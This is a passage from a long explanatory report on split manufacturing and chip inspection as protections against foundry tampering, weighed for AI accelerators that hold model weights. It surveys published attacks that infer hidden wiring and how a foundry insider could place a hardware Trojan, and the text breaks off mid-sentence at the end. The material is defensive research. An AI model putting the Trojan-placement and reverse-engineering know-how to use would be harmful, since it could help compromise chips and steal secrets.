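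The second factory must then align its patterns with those already on the wafer. A lithography machine positions each new pattern by finding marks that earlier steps left on the wafer, and in a split process another company made those marks with different machines. The surface must also be flat enough to stay within the second factory's depth of field, the range of heights at which the projected image is sharp. According to NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), aligning the masks generally requires the two companies to share information about their processes.

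Split manufacturing also makes testing harder. The first factory cannot run the chip because most of its gates aren't connected yet. It can measure separate test transistors on the wafer, which show whether the manufacturing process is working properly but not whether a particular die works. Nobody can test a complete circuit until the second factory has finished the wiring. If a die fails then, the cause could be a bad transistor, a poor joint at the split or a fault in the upper layers, and neither factory has the records to tell which. In IARPA's program, the finished wafers or dies went back to the design teams for testing, while Sandia made only minimal measurements of test transistors and circuits.

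### Where to cut

A split after the first metal layer hides nearly all the connections between gates from the first factory, which sees the gates and the short wires inside them. But the second factory has to make the next layer, whose wires are almost as fine as those in the first. Polla acknowledged that the lowest wiring layers need the same level of factory capability as the transistors.

Wire spacing shows how quickly the task gets easier in the higher layers. Engineers measure it as pitch, the distance from a point on one wire to the same point on the next. The following figures come from NanGate's 45 nm library, a set of design rules that researchers often use.

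| Last layer made by the first factory | Finest pitch the second factory must make |
|---|---|
| Metal 1 | 140 nm |
| Metal 3 | 280 nm |
| Metal 6 | 800 nm |
| Metal 8 | 1,600 nm |

A factory several generations behind could easily make wires at 800 nm, but by that point the first foundry has made most of the connections itself. In an encryption circuit of about 50,000 gates described by Perez and Pagliarini, only 1,343 of 49,951 connections used the fourth metal layer or higher, so a split after the third layer would have hidden less than 3 percent of them. Larger chips use their upper layers more because they have more long wires, but short connections between neighboring gates still make up most of the circuit.

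An early split therefore needs a secure factory nearly as good as the untrusted one. Perez and Pagliarini conclude that if the customer wants the best transistors available, the trusted foundry can't offer only a legacy process, though a mature process still in use might be enough. This weakens the case for split manufacturing, which interested DoD and the intelligence agencies because their own factories were old.

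Polla suggested that the overseas foundry could hide more of the design by making a gate array, a regular grid of identical transistors that reveals nothing about the final circuit. The secure factory could check the grid for added circuits before wiring it, and the repeating pattern would make them easier to see. Polla conceded that this would involve "a significant design quality compromise", because designers could no longer choose the best transistor for each job.

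*Automatic obfuscated cell layout for trusted split-foundry design* (Otero, Tse and colleagues, 2015) describes a milder version from Cornell, software that disguises the arrangement of a circuit's transistors without changing the circuit itself. One setting makes the gates look alike in size and spacing, partly by adding dummy transistors. In simulations of an adder, which sums two numbers, the area grew from 462 to 717 square micrometers and the speed fell from 568 to 486 MHz, according to Perez and Pagliarini. An adder 55 percent larger and 14 percent slower may be acceptable in a military radio, but few buyers of AI accelerators, who pay for speed and silicon area, would accept such losses across a whole processor.

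### The chips the teams built

Carnegie Mellon's team produced the most detailed measurements. It designed 130 nm test chips that GlobalFoundries started in Singapore and IBM finished in Burlington. In one paper, whose abstract Nenni reprints, the team reports that chips split after the first metal layer were only negligibly slower or larger than chips made entirely overseas.

*Efficient and secure intellectual property (IP) design with split fabrication* (Vaidyanathan, Liu and colleagues, 2014) examines ready-made circuit blocks, which previous research on split chips had neglected. The team built a one-kilobit memory for image processing and compared it with a conventional version that GlobalFoundries made from start to finish. The split version used 75 percent of the area and 88 percent of the power at the same clock speed. This improvement came from a more efficient design method, which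 the team used only for the split version. The experiment therefore shows that splitting did not prevent a good result, but it cannot isolate the effect of splitting. The second design, a 15-bit digital-to-analog converter, gives a fairer comparison. Its two versions differed by less than the measurement noise.

According to Perez and Pagliarini, three papers on such chips show a fault rate of about zero and a performance loss of about 5 percent. The fault rate is weak evidence of yield because the team measured only ten memory chips. Even if all ten worked, the true failure rate could have been as high as 26 percent, since at that rate ten good chips in a row would still occur about one time in twenty.

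The largest known logic design from the program was Cornell's asynchronous FPGA, with 1.3 million transistors. An asynchronous circuit has no common clock, so each part signals to the next when its result is ready. Perez and Pagliarini report that the Cornell group also used split manufacturing for a 65 nm test chip based on the FPGA, but that the chip lacked the disguises described above, which the group tested only in simulation.

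This was impressive work for a university team, but the design was a favorable case for split manufacturing. An asynchronous circuit can usually tolerate wires that are slower than expected because it waits for each result. An FPGA's design also reveals less than a custom chip's, because the user decides later what the chip will do. The FPGA's success doesn't show that a processor running at a fixed, high clock speed would work if it were made the same way.

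According to the 2013 conference report, the program was moving to 65 nm and planned to reach 28 nm in 2014. Later academic papers mention a 28 nm split that Samsung ran between its factories in Austin, Texas, and South Korea. This split is close to the program's final target and is the most advanced in the open literature. Samsung avoided much of the difficulty of split manufacturing because it owned both factories and could share process information freely between them.

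IBM and GlobalFoundries had the advantage of having belonged, with Samsung, to the Common Platform, an alliance that coordinated its members' manufacturing processes. Perez and Pagliarini write that the alliance, by then defunct, could have helped the industry adopt split manufacturing. All the companies behind the 130 nm and 28 nm results had been members, so these results provide little evidence about whether two unrelated foundries could do the same.

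### What followed the program

In 2015 GlobalFoundries, which had made the untrusted half of the test chips, took over IBM's factories, including the Vermont plant that had made the trusted half. DoD could still impose security rules on that plant, but a repeat of the experiment would have relied on barriers inside one company to keep the two halves of a design apart.

The Trusted Integrated Chips program also had not given DoD another way to buy chips. At an Air Force workshop in March 2016, which the National Academies documented, the service's senior science official said there were no current alternatives to the trusted foundry model. A DARPA manager at the workshop considered the trusted foundry era over for advanced chips and described tools for checking the integrity and authenticity of parts.

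The clearest verdict came a year later, when NDIA's working group examined split manufacturing as one of several ways to use commercial foundries and concluded that it would not be practical in the near future. The method might give customers access to special technologies if both factories were already trusted, but the group saw "no visible near-term likelihood" for an untrusted front-end factory, the case IARPA cared about. The group's members knew the program well. A Sandia engineer led the subcommittee on split fabrication, and Dan Radack, who had given the 2013 progress report, also contributed.

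The group thought that each new pairing of factories would amount to a new manufacturing process that somebody would have to develop and qualify. Customers would also expect a library of proven circuit blocks for it. An industry executive told the group that companies were spending about $500 million a year developing such blocks for TSMC's processes. The two foundries would also have to license some of their most sensitive information to each other in return for a small amount of unusual business.

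Research continued on a smaller scale. By 2019 the National Science Foundation was funding work on design software for split chips. In the Army Research Laboratory report *Revisiting Obfuscation Metrics for Trusted Fabrication of Designs*, Nigussie (2023) still called split fabrication the most promising way to hide a design. The version he studied divides the circuit between two finished chips, one on top of the other, and hides the connections in a layer between them. Each factory makes complete chips, so they don't have to hand over half-made wafers.

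Nigussie tried several ways of dividing eight designs, the largest with 1.5 million logic cells. Sending every connection from one chip to the other would hide the most, but he called the resulting penalties in speed, power and area "untenable." He proposed starting with about 41 percent of the connections along a typical signal path. At that level, when software compared half of the divided design with the original, about half of the points it checked no longer matched. The study used design files, and the laboratory did not make the chips.

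Nobody has publicly reported a production chip made by split manufacturing. IARPA's later description of the program repeats its goal but gives no results. A classified product could exist, but the NDIA group, which included people well placed to know of a workable process, advised against relying on split manufacturing. In 2020 Perez and Pagliarini found no industry-supported way to make split chips. They also noted that nobody could study yield at volume because no split chips were being mass-produced.

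### What a split would demand of an accelerator

The finest wires on the newest processes have a pitch of roughly 20 to 40 nm. The most advanced accredited plant, GlobalFoundries' 12 nm factory in Malta, New York, makes wires about twice as far apart. It could therefore take over a modern accelerator only a few layers above the first metal layer, after the overseas foundry had made most of the short connections. A secure factory able to make the lower layers would need much of the equipment of a leading-edge plant, and DoD had looked for alternatives because it could not afford such a plant.

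Contamination is another obstacle. Traces of some metals can ruin transistors, and shared machines can carry them from one wafer to the next, so factories strictly control what they put into their equipment. A secure factory that receives partly finished wafers from another company would need to qualify materials it did not choose or reserve machines for them. NDIA also mentions heat stress and poor adhesion, either of which could make layers crack or peel apart after the second factory adds its own.

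Split manufacturing complicates the question of who pays for failures. A foundry that makes the whole wafer can trace a fault through its own records and correct it, but when two foundries share the work, each has a reason to blame the other. Their losses also compound. If each foundry's work leaves 90 percent of the dies good, only 81 percent survive both. One wafer holds about 64 of the largest processor dies, so a single alignment error at the second foundry could destroy a full wafer of expensive processors that the first had made correctly. A foundry with plenty of ordinary customers has little reason to accept that liability, so the government would probably have to cover it.

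Purchased circuit blocks also complicate split manufacturing. Memory blocks typically use four or five metal layers, according to Perez and Pagliarini, so an early split cuts through them and somebody has to redesign them under the hybrid rules. For some blocks, the vendor gives the customer only an outline and the foundry inserts the real layout later, so the customer has no layout to divide. Accelerators contain a great deal of on-chip memory and many high-speed links, which are often purchased blocks of this kind.

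The newest processes also change the order of manufacture. Intel's 18A, for example, puts the power wiring on the back of the wafer. The factory builds the transistors and signal wiring on the front, bonds that side to a second wafer for support, grinds away most of the original silicon, and then adds the power wiring to the back. In a split process, the secure factory would have to make the front wiring before the bonding and grinding could begin. It could do the remaining steps itself if it acquired the machines and learned to align the back of the wafer with transistors it hadn't made. Or it could return the wafers to the first foundry, which would then have the complete circuit. Moving power to the back leaves more room for signal wires on the front and might allow slightly wider ones, but this benefit would be small compared with the extra work.

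Even a successful split would protect model weights only indirectly. The overseas foundry would still make every transistor in the accelerator, so the split would help only if the foundry's staff couldn't tell where a Trojan would be useful. Perez and Pagliarini warn that an attacker can easily recognize regular structures such as memory from the transistor layers alone. An accelerator holds decrypted weights in its on-chip memory while it computes.

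## Experiments on what a foundry can infer from half a chip

Split manufacturing works only if the foundry that makes the transistors cannot deduce the wiring that the second factory adds. Researchers began testing this in 2013, while IARPA's program was still running. They worked from layout files of complete circuits, so they didn't need half-made wafers. They deleted the upper layers from the files and wrote software to guess the missing connections. They could then check the guesses against the original layouts.

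### Copying a design and planting a Trojan

A dishonest foundry employee might want to copy the design or plant a Trojan in it. A working copy needs nearly every connection to be correct, because one wrong wire can corrupt many of a circuit's outputs.

Inserting a targeted Trojan requires much less information than copying the chip. To leak an encryption key, the attacker has to find only the circuit that holds the key, a signal that can switch the Trojan on at the right time, and a gap in the layout where a few extra transistors will fit. A high rate of wrong guesses can therefore prevent someone from copying the chip without stopping an attacker who needs to identify a single gate.

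Most of the studies assume that the attacker has the complete lower layers and nothing else. The attacker can easily turn these into a list of gates and visible wires, since the foundry often supplies the library of standard gates the designers used.

### Why distance gives the wiring away

Suppose a designer divides a circuit into two neighboring blocks, and five wires run from the first block to the second in the hidden layers. The foundry sees five outputs along one edge and five inputs along the facing edge. If any output could feed any combination of inputs, there would be 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible ways to wire them. But layout software normally brings a signal into a block once and branches it inside, so an attacker at the foundry can assume one input for each output. That leaves 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 pairings. For *N* wires, the same assumption reduces the number of possibilities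 from 2 to the power *N*² to *N*!.

Layout software also places connected gates close together, because long wires slow a chip down and waste power. With five outputs down one edge and five inputs down the other, there are 120 possible pairings. Only 8 remain if each output feeds the input directly opposite or one next to that input.

Electrical rules eliminate more pairings. Joining output 2 to input 3 might create a loop, in which a signal feeds back into the gate that produced it. Designers rarely allow this in ordinary logic, so the attacker can discard the 2 pairings that include that wire. If the gate behind output 5 is too weak to drive input 4, the attacker can discard another 2. This leaves 4 candidates out of 120, and the attacker can start with the one that needs the least wire.

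### The main attacks

Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri (2013), in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, turned this reasoning into the first published attack. Their "proximity attack" connects each loose end to the nearest one that the rules allow. They tried it on nine circuits from ISCAS-85, a set of small designs chosen decades earlier for comparing chip-testing methods. The largest has 3,513 gates. They divided each circuit into two blocks, laid it out at 45 nm, and hid the wires between the blocks and those to the chip's external connections. The attack restored 96 percent of the hidden wires on average.

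This setting favored the attacker, who had few wires to restore and could use the boundary between the blocks to rule out wrong answers. Designers now often flatten a circuit, letting the software place all the gates together without fixed blocks. Perez and Pagliarini report that the proximity attack got only 42 percent right on a flattened version of c7552, the largest ISCAS-85 circuit.

Wang and colleagues presented an attack for flattened layouts in 2016. Besides distance and loops, it considers how much load each gate can drive, which way the cut wires point and how long a signal may take to arrive. This "network-flow" attack connects every input to an output, keeping the total length of the connections as short as possible without exceeding any output's load limit. Perez and Pagliarini report that it restored 93 percent of the connections in c7552. On b18, a benchmark with about 94,000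 gates, it restored 17 percent, while using proximity alone restored less than 1 percent.

Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network on nine layouts, checked it on five others and then attacked 16 circuits. For each loose wire end leading to one or more inputs, the software shortlists 31 possible sources. The network scores them using measurements such as distance and load, together with small images of the wiring around each end. The researchers measured success by the correct connection rate:

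CCR = Σ *cᵢxᵢ* / Σ *cᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the number of gate inputs that depend on loose end *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the attacker picks the right source and 0 otherwise. A wire that feeds ten gates therefore counts ten times as much as a wire that feeds one.

They split each layout after the first metal layer and again after the third. They ran the network-flow attack on the same files with a limit of 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours. The results for four of the circuits show how much the split layer and circuit size matter.

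| Circuit and split | Loose ends to match | Network-flow attack | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| c432, after metal 1 | 231 | 11% | 8% |
| c432, after metal 3 | 43 | 77% | 86% |
| c7552, after metal 1 | 2,008 | 12% | 11% |
| c7552, after metal 3 | 296 | 50% | 72% |
| b14, after metal 1 | 6,338 | out of time | 9% |
| b14, after metal 3 | 2,117 | 30% | 30% |
| b18, after metal 1 | 84,292 | out of time | 5% |
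| b18, after metal 3 | 32,719 | out of time | 24% |

The neural network averaged 66 percent after metal 3 and 11 percent after metal 1. These averages exclude the circuits on which the network-flow attack timed out, mostly the largest ones. With all 16 circuits included, the average after metal 3 falls to about 61 percent.

The network-flow attack restored 50 percent of c7552 in this test, far below the 93 percent in the survey. Perez and Pagliarini give no split layer for the higher figure, and a percentage for an attack means little without it. A higher split, which hides fewer wires, or a different layout of the same circuit could explain the gap.

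The low scores on big circuits are still much better than chance. When b18 is split after metal 3, each loose end has 9,359 possible sources, so a random guess would be right about 0.01 percent of the time. The neural network was right 24 percent of the time and took less than eight minutes.

The most complete recovery came from Chen and colleagues, who in 2019 assumed that the foundry also had a working copy of the chip. Their software represents the hidden wiring as a bank of switches and searches for settings that make the half-known circuit behave like the real one. Perez and Pagliarini report that it found a logically correct circuit for every benchmark tested, including b18. For seven circuits the recovered wiring matched the original exactly, and for the others the wiring differed but the circuit behaved the same way. A follow-up the same year used distance to shorten the search.

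Researchers have since tried graph neural networks, which learn from how gates are connected. *MaliGNNoma* (2024), a paper on malicious circuits in shared programmable chips, cites one such attack on split layouts, UN-SPLIT.

### Defenses and what they cost

Designers can mislead the attacker by breaking the link between distance and connection, but this usually means longer wires or extra gates.

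Rajendran and colleagues proposed swapping the positions of pins on the edges of blocks, so that the nearest pin is often the wrong one. They judged the result by the Hamming distance, the share of output bits that differ between the real circuit and the attacker's reconstruction. The ideal is 50 percent, because an attacker who got every bit wrong could invert them all. The swaps reduced the share of correct connections only from 96 to 87 percent, yet the average Hamming distance was 42 percent. In one circuit, the attacker had 85 percent of the connections right and still got half the output bits wrong.

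That is useful against copying, but it would do much less to stop a targeted Trojan, since the attacker still has most of the wiring around any gate. The researchers acknowledged that swapping could lengthen wires but published no figures for area or delay.

Another method, wire lifting, moves chosen wires from the visible layers into the hidden ones. In *Concerted Wire Lifting*, Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2021) write that the trade-off between cost and security limits the adoption of split manufacturing. Their method lifts wires that feed many gates, controls the distance between the loose ends, and adds false partners for short wires, until it reaches the designer's cost limit. Perez and Pagliarini describe an earlier version of the work, in which the method reduced the correctly inferred connections in c7552 from 98 percent to zero but increased the circuit's area by 16.7 percent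 and its power use by 9.3 percent.

Lifting wires takes a lot of chip area when the split is high in the stack. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), in *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention*, moved randomly chosen wires to the eighth metal layer and found a severe increase in area. The coarse wires there leave little spare room, so the designer has to enlarge the die.

Designers can also change where the gates sit. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, responded to the network-flow attack, which they said had shown most earlier work on split manufacturing to be highly vulnerable. Their approach minimizes the mutual information between distance and connection:

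I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

X is the distance between two gates, D records whether a wire joins them, and H measures uncertainty. If the result is zero, the attacker learns nothing about the connection from the distance. Completely random placement comes close to this. With a split after metal 1, it reduced the share of connections in c7552 that the attacker inferred correctly from 13 percent to less than 1 percent.

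Perez and Pagliarini give conflicting accounts of the overhead of random placement. Their table lists it as below 10 percent for power, performance and area, while their text calls it excessive. The text seems more plausible for a large chip, where random placement would put many connected gates millimeters apart. The researchers also tried a milder version that sorts the gates into groups, so that no two gates in a group are connected, and keeps each group together on the chip. It left the attacker with 2 percent.

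*Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) starts from a deliberately miswired circuit. The software lays out the gates based on the false connections, and the trusted factory restores the true ones in the upper layers. An attacker who infers connections from the distance between gates is therefore misled. Perez and Pagliarini list zero correctly inferred connections for both c432 and c7552, with a total overhead below 10 percent.

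Disguising the gates, as Cornell's software did for an adder, has much higher overhead. Jagasivamani and colleagues (2014), also in the survey, built a multiplier from a restricted set of simple gates so that the mix of gates would reveal less about its purpose. This increased the multiplier's area by 95 percent and cut its timing slack, the spare time before a signal is due, by 65 percent. AI accelerators consist largely of multipliers, so the overhead would be large for them.

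The zeros in these tests apply only to the attacks that the researchers ran. In *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues (2019) wanted a guarantee that would hold against better guessing. They added gates that work correctly only if each receives the right constant, a 0 or a 1, through the hidden wiring. The cells that supply these constants are placed at random on the chip, and loops, timing and load give the attacker no clue about which cell connects to which gate. With 128 such bits, the attacker would have to search 2¹²⁸ combinations.

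Their proof covers only recovery of the whole circuit, so an attacker might still be able to recognize one sensitive block and attach something to it. The proof also assumes that the foundry has no working chip and that the buyer of the finished product is trustworthy.

### k-security

*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) considers an attacker who has already stolen the netlist. The netlist shows what every gate does and how the gates connect, but the attacker still has to work out which gate on the wafer corresponds to which gate in the netlist. The visible wires help with this, so the designer hides enough of them from the foundry to leave several possible matches.

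Imeson and colleagues call a layout k-secure if every gate looks like at least *k* − 1 others. The attacker may be able to find the target with certainty when *k* is 1, but when *k* is 50, one random guess among the candidates has at most a 2 percent chance of being right. The attacker could put a Trojan at all 50, but that needs more free space and gives inspectors more changes to find.

Such protection requires a lot of wire. In the c432 circuit, hiding every wire gave a *k* of only 48 and increased the wire length by 477 percent, according to Perez and Pagliarini. A later method, which also adds dummy gates and wires, needed 18 percent more area and 180 percent more wire for a *k* of 15 on a small benchmark. For a *k* of 25, the increases were 58 and 295 percent. Patnaik and colleagues' 2019 method spreads the circuit over two stacked chips and protects chosen structures. They report that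 an attacker would have a 0.25 percent chance of correctly placing a targeted Trojan in b19, a large benchmark.

k-security does nothing against random sabotage. An employee who wants military radios to fail early can weaken transistors anywhere that matters to the circuit, and doesn't need to know which of 50 similar gates is which.

It also assumes that only one of the look-alikes is worth attacking. That may be true of the gate that enables a missile's fuse, but it is less true of an accelerator, whose many identical arithmetic units and memory banks all handle model weights at some point. An attacker who can't tell two memory banks apart could choose either and still collect part of the model.

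### From benchmark circuits to accelerators

One of the largest circuits in these experiments is superblue1, a layout benchmark with about 847,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, it would have about 3.4 million transistors, and a processor with 50 billion would have nearly 15,000 times as many.

Attacks on superblue1 have recovered few of its connections. Magaña and colleagues (2016) split it after the second metal layer and got at most 5.5 percent of the connections right. Zhang and colleagues (2018) used machine learning on a split after the fourth layer and got 2.6 percent. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) describes the original proximity attack as accurate on small designs but not on larger ones.

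The attacker learns more than these rates suggest. Magaña's team also drew a search area around each cut wire, and with one method the right partner lay inside it 82 percent of the time. Zhang's software produced a list of candidates that contained the right answer in 75 percent of cases. According to Li and colleagues, such lists can include hundreds or thousands of candidates per wire. Nobody could rebuild a whole processor from them, but someone interested in one register could study the candidates for its wires closely and look for other clues.

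Size may also matter less beyond a certain point. In Li and colleagues' tests on circuits split after metal 3, the neural network's score fell from 72 percent on c7552 to 24 percent on a circuit with 4,910 loose ends. It was 19 percent on a circuit with 16,190 loose ends and 24 percent on b18, which has 32,719. This is possibly because most wires are short in a chip of any size, so the number of plausible partners depends on how densely the gates are packed. A few circuits are not enough to establish this, and none of them resembles an accelerator.

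Repetition makes an accelerator easier to reconstruct than its size suggests. If the attacker restores one arithmetic unit correctly, the same answer may apply to thousands of copies. Perez and Pagliarini say this could happen in any design with repeated blocks, but that researchers have not agreed on how useful a partly restored circuit would be to an attacker. The foundry may also recognize blocks it has made for other customers.

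An attacker with only the lower layers would therefore probably fail to copy a whole accelerator by any published method, but would have a much better chance of finding the parts that handle model weights.

Designers of multi-die packages could hide wiring in the interposer, a base layer that carries connections between the dies. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) recommends this as a form of split manufacturing, because the foundries that make the dies never see how the dies connect. The technique would hide little in a typical accelerator, because the links to memory follow published standards and the foundry still makes the entire processor die, including its on-chip memory.

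### Chips that an adversary can buy

DoD might order a few hundred copies of an encryption chip and keep them all under guard. An adversary would have to steal one or capture a radio containing one to see the hidden wiring. The wiring could stay secret for years, and in that case split manufacturing would make a targeted Trojan much harder to place.

A company that sells accelerators by the million can't prevent an adversary from getting one. A laboratory can open the package, strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each one and trace the wires. *SoK* (2026) surveys two decades of research on this reverse engineering. Patnaik and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the tools and skills were becoming cheaper and more accessible, even for high-end chips.

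An accomplice at the foundry makes the job even easier, because the foundry already has exact drawings of the transistors and lower wires. The laboratory then only has to recover the layers that the second factory added, which are also the coarsest on the chip and the easiest to photograph. Once the adversary has combined the two halves, the foundry can plant a Trojan in later production runs of the same design.

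An attacker can also use the purchased chip to defeat the more sophisticated defenses. It can serve as the working copy that Chen's attack requires. Perez and Pagliarini regard that requirement as a serious limit because military and space chips are not freely available. Accelerators, however, usually are available. A laboratory that traces the upper wiring can also read the 128 hidden bits in Sengupta and colleagues' scheme, which are the same in every copy of the chip.

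Split manufacturing would still give some protection to the first production run, which the foundry makes before anyone can buy the product. That protection is weaker if the company has sold an earlier version. Patnaik and colleagues point out that chip companies extend existing designs, citing the processors in Apple's 2016 and 2017 iPhones. The foundry can compare the new layout with the old chip and concentrate on the parts that have changed.

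An AI developer that designed its own accelerators and used them only in its own data centers would be closer to DoD's situation. But it would have to keep track of hundreds of thousands of chips, including failed ones sent out for repair or scrap, because an adversary who obtained one could learn the wiring of all the others.

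## DARPA's inspection programs and the search for tampering in finished chips

Split manufacturing hides some of a chip's wiring from the foundry, but an adversary who buys the finished chip can recover it. With inspection, DoD can let any factory see the whole design and make the chip, then check whether the delivered part matches the design. According to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*, the Defense Science Board was especially alarmed in 2005 that no existing test could detect a sabotaged chip. DARPA responded with two research programs. TRUST in Integrated Circuits started in late 2007, and DARPA invited proposals for Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) in 2010.

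### How TRUST scored detection

DARPA assumed the attacker was a state with a modern chip industry, talented people and plenty of time, according to *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (Collins, 2007). Collins, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the program, wrote that nobody could rely on reverse engineering to detect unwanted changes to a chip. He listed doing so at a reasonable cost and speed among the program's main challenges.

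TRUST covered changes an attacker might make during the design of a custom chip, its manufacture in an untrusted foundry, or the programming of an FPGA. Collins (2008), in *Trust in Integrated Circuits*, suggested that changes made during design might be the hardest of the three to detect. Commercial design software checks that a circuit does everything in its specification, but generally not whether it also does something else. Purchased circuit blocks make this problem worse because many contain functions the customer never uses.

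MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute supplied the test chips, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory devised the scoring, and Raytheon led the main group of contractors. The university's contract for the test chips was worth $13 million, more than Raytheon's contract for any of the program's three one-year phases, which were worth $11.9 million, $10.7 million and $10.7 million.

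DARPA wanted inspection methods to find any unexpected change to a chip, malicious or not. It scored each method on the share of changed transistors it found and the share of unchanged ones it wrongly flagged. An example from Collins's 2007 slides shows why both numbers matter. In the example, someone adds two transistors to a chip that has a million. A method that examines individual transistors might find one of the two and wrongly flag four others, so it detects 50 percent with a false-alarm rate of 4 in a million. Another method might report only that an adder with 2,048 transistors is faulty. If both additions are in that adder, the method detects 100 percent of them but also flags 2,046 unchanged transistors.

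The second result would have failed TRUST's first phase. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the targets. For chips from an untrusted foundry, contractors had 480 hours of human and machine time to find 90 percent of changed transistors, with at most one false alarm per thousand, in a chip of 100,000 transistors. The detection target was also 90 percent for FPGAs, but 80 percent for changes made during the design of custom chips. DARPA planned to raise the number of transistors and tighten the other limits in later phases.

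In January 2008 DARPA began a qualifying round with three contractors. Each received four identical copies of a chip with hidden malicious circuitry and had a few months to find as much of it as it could, according to *Hunt for kill switch in microchips* (2008), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article.

DARPA's public accounts of TRUST include the targets but not the results. DARPA had called the targets "go/no-go" milestones, so Raytheon's second and third contracts suggest that it met the earlier ones, but DARPA could also have relaxed them.

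Even full success in the first phase would have fallen far short of what inspecting an AI accelerator requires. A processor with 50 billion transistors has 500,000 times as many as were planned for the first test chips, so a laboratory would have to work 500,000 times faster to examine it in the same 480 hours. At one false alarm per thousand transistors, the laboratory would then have to recheck 50 million of them.

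### Chips that come without a design

TRUST's contractors had a trusted design to compare with the chip, but DoD usually lacks one for the catalog parts that make up most of the chips in its weapons. IRIS therefore set a harder problem: according to DARPA's *IRIS*, researchers had to work out a chip's function from limited specifications without destroying the chip. They also had to judge from a few samples how long it would last, which matters because an attacker or a dealer in used parts may supply chips that work at first and fail early.

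The Information Sciences Institute again made the test chips, under contracts of $6.6 million in 2011 and $8.4 million in 2012. The best-known product of IRIS is a microscope from the research company SRI International. It scans a chip with a narrow infrared laser beam. Silicon is transparent to this light, so the operator can look through the back of the chip and see how it is built and how parts of it behave. DARPA (2014) announced that SRI had delivered the microscope to the Navy laboratory at Crane, Indiana, where engineers would use it to examine suspect chips, including ones police had confiscated.

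Infrared imaging is a good tool for detecting counterfeits, which often contain the wrong die or an old one with a new label. It is less suited to finding a careful change to a recent processor, because the light has a wavelength of about a micrometer and blurs together many neighboring transistors on a modern chip, even with special lenses. DARPA lists IRIS as complete but doesn't report in its summaries what share of the planted changes the researchers found.

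### The Joint Federated Assurance Center

DoD program offices can now take a suspect part to the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of DoD organizations that look for security flaws in software and hardware. *Joint Federated Assurance Center Overview* (Nowotny, 2022) traces JFAC to the defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2013 and 2014. JFAC's hardware laboratories belong to the NSA, the Air Force, the Navy at Crane and the Army, and can analyze a chip for a program that doesn't have its own microscopes or specialists. The law that governs JFAC, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4129*, also requires it to develop and test ways of validating chips and to write decision guides for program offices.

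JFAC uses three levels of assurance to help programs decide how much protection a chip needs, but it does not inspect every chip that DoD buys. A chip's level depends on how much the country would be harmed if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it, and on how important the chip is to the system. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists recommended practices for FPGAs at all three levels. By August 2026, the NSA had published recommended practices for custom chips only at the lowest level. According to Rambus, this level covers chips whose failure could reduce a US government capability but would leave essential ones available.

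Rambus also notes that the new guidance generally does not cover confidentiality, except where it overlaps with assurance. A Trojan that copied model weights would involve both, since someone would have altered the chip to steal a secret.

### Testing what the chip does

The cheapest inspection is functional testing, in which engineers run test patterns through the chip, as its maker already does to find defects. This will probably catch crude sabotage, or a Trojan that is always on and changes the results.

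Functional testing is poor at catching a Trojan that acts only after a rare event. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ possibilities, or about 18 billion billion, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all. The attacker can make the search longer by requiring several numbers in a certain order. Engineers can improve their chances by concentrating on signals that rarely change, which are natural places to attach a trigger, but they can't test every sequence of events in a large processor.

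Some Trojans never change a chip's outputs. They might leak a key through small variations in its power use, which a functional test doesn't measure. A foundry employee could also weaken transistors so that they fail in three years, and the chip would still pass a test at delivery.

### Comparing power and timing with a reference

Extra transistors use power and slow down the wires they touch. Inspectors can measure a chip's power use, signal delays or radio emissions and compare them with those of a chip they know to be clean. These properties are called side channels because they give information about the circuit outside its normal outputs. Measuring them doesn't damage the chip, so inspectors could in principle test every chip.

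To get a clean reference, inspectors can measure several chips, strip them down to confirm that they match the design, and keep the measurements. If they skipped that check and the foundry had altered every chip, the reference would include the alteration. A simulation of the design can also serve as a reference, but it never matches the manufacturing process exactly.

The main limit of the method is that no two chips have exactly the same transistors, so their power use and timing differ even without tampering. Researchers have built test chips with timing circuits that resolve about 25 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and have averaged measurements over many chips to cancel out the differences between them. These techniques have revealed a few added gates in small encryption circuits. Inactive Trojans are harder to find because they draw very little power until triggered.

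Trojans are much harder to detect in an accelerator with 50 billion transistors. A Trojan of 1,000 gates, at four transistors each, would add only 4,000 transistors, or eight millionths of one percent. If power use varies by 1 percent from chip to chip, the average over *n* chips varies by 1/√*n* percent. An average over 10,000 chips would therefore still vary by 0.01 percent, more than a thousand times the Trojan's share of the transistors. Inspectors can do better by measuring one small region at a time, but averaging still helps only if the foundry altered most of the chips, because a few altered ones would barely change the average.

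### Stripping the chip and photographing it

The most direct evidence of tampering comes from stripping a chip layer by layer, a method an adversary can also use to trace hidden wiring. Technicians photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope, then polish or etch it away. Software joins the images, aligns them with the layout file and checks for differences. It has to ignore legitimate changes by the foundry, such as adding unused pieces of metal and cutting small holes in wide wires so that the surface polishes evenly.

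Puschner, Moos and colleagues carried out the best public test of this method in 2023. Moos had earlier designed several chips and had them made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, so the team had both the chips and their layout files. Because the researchers couldn't add Trojans to finished chips, Moos changed the layout files instead, which created small mismatches between the designs and the real chips. His colleagues then searched for the mismatches without knowing where or what they were.

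They took several thousand images of the lowest layers, which hold the standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that perform logical operations. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* gives the results:

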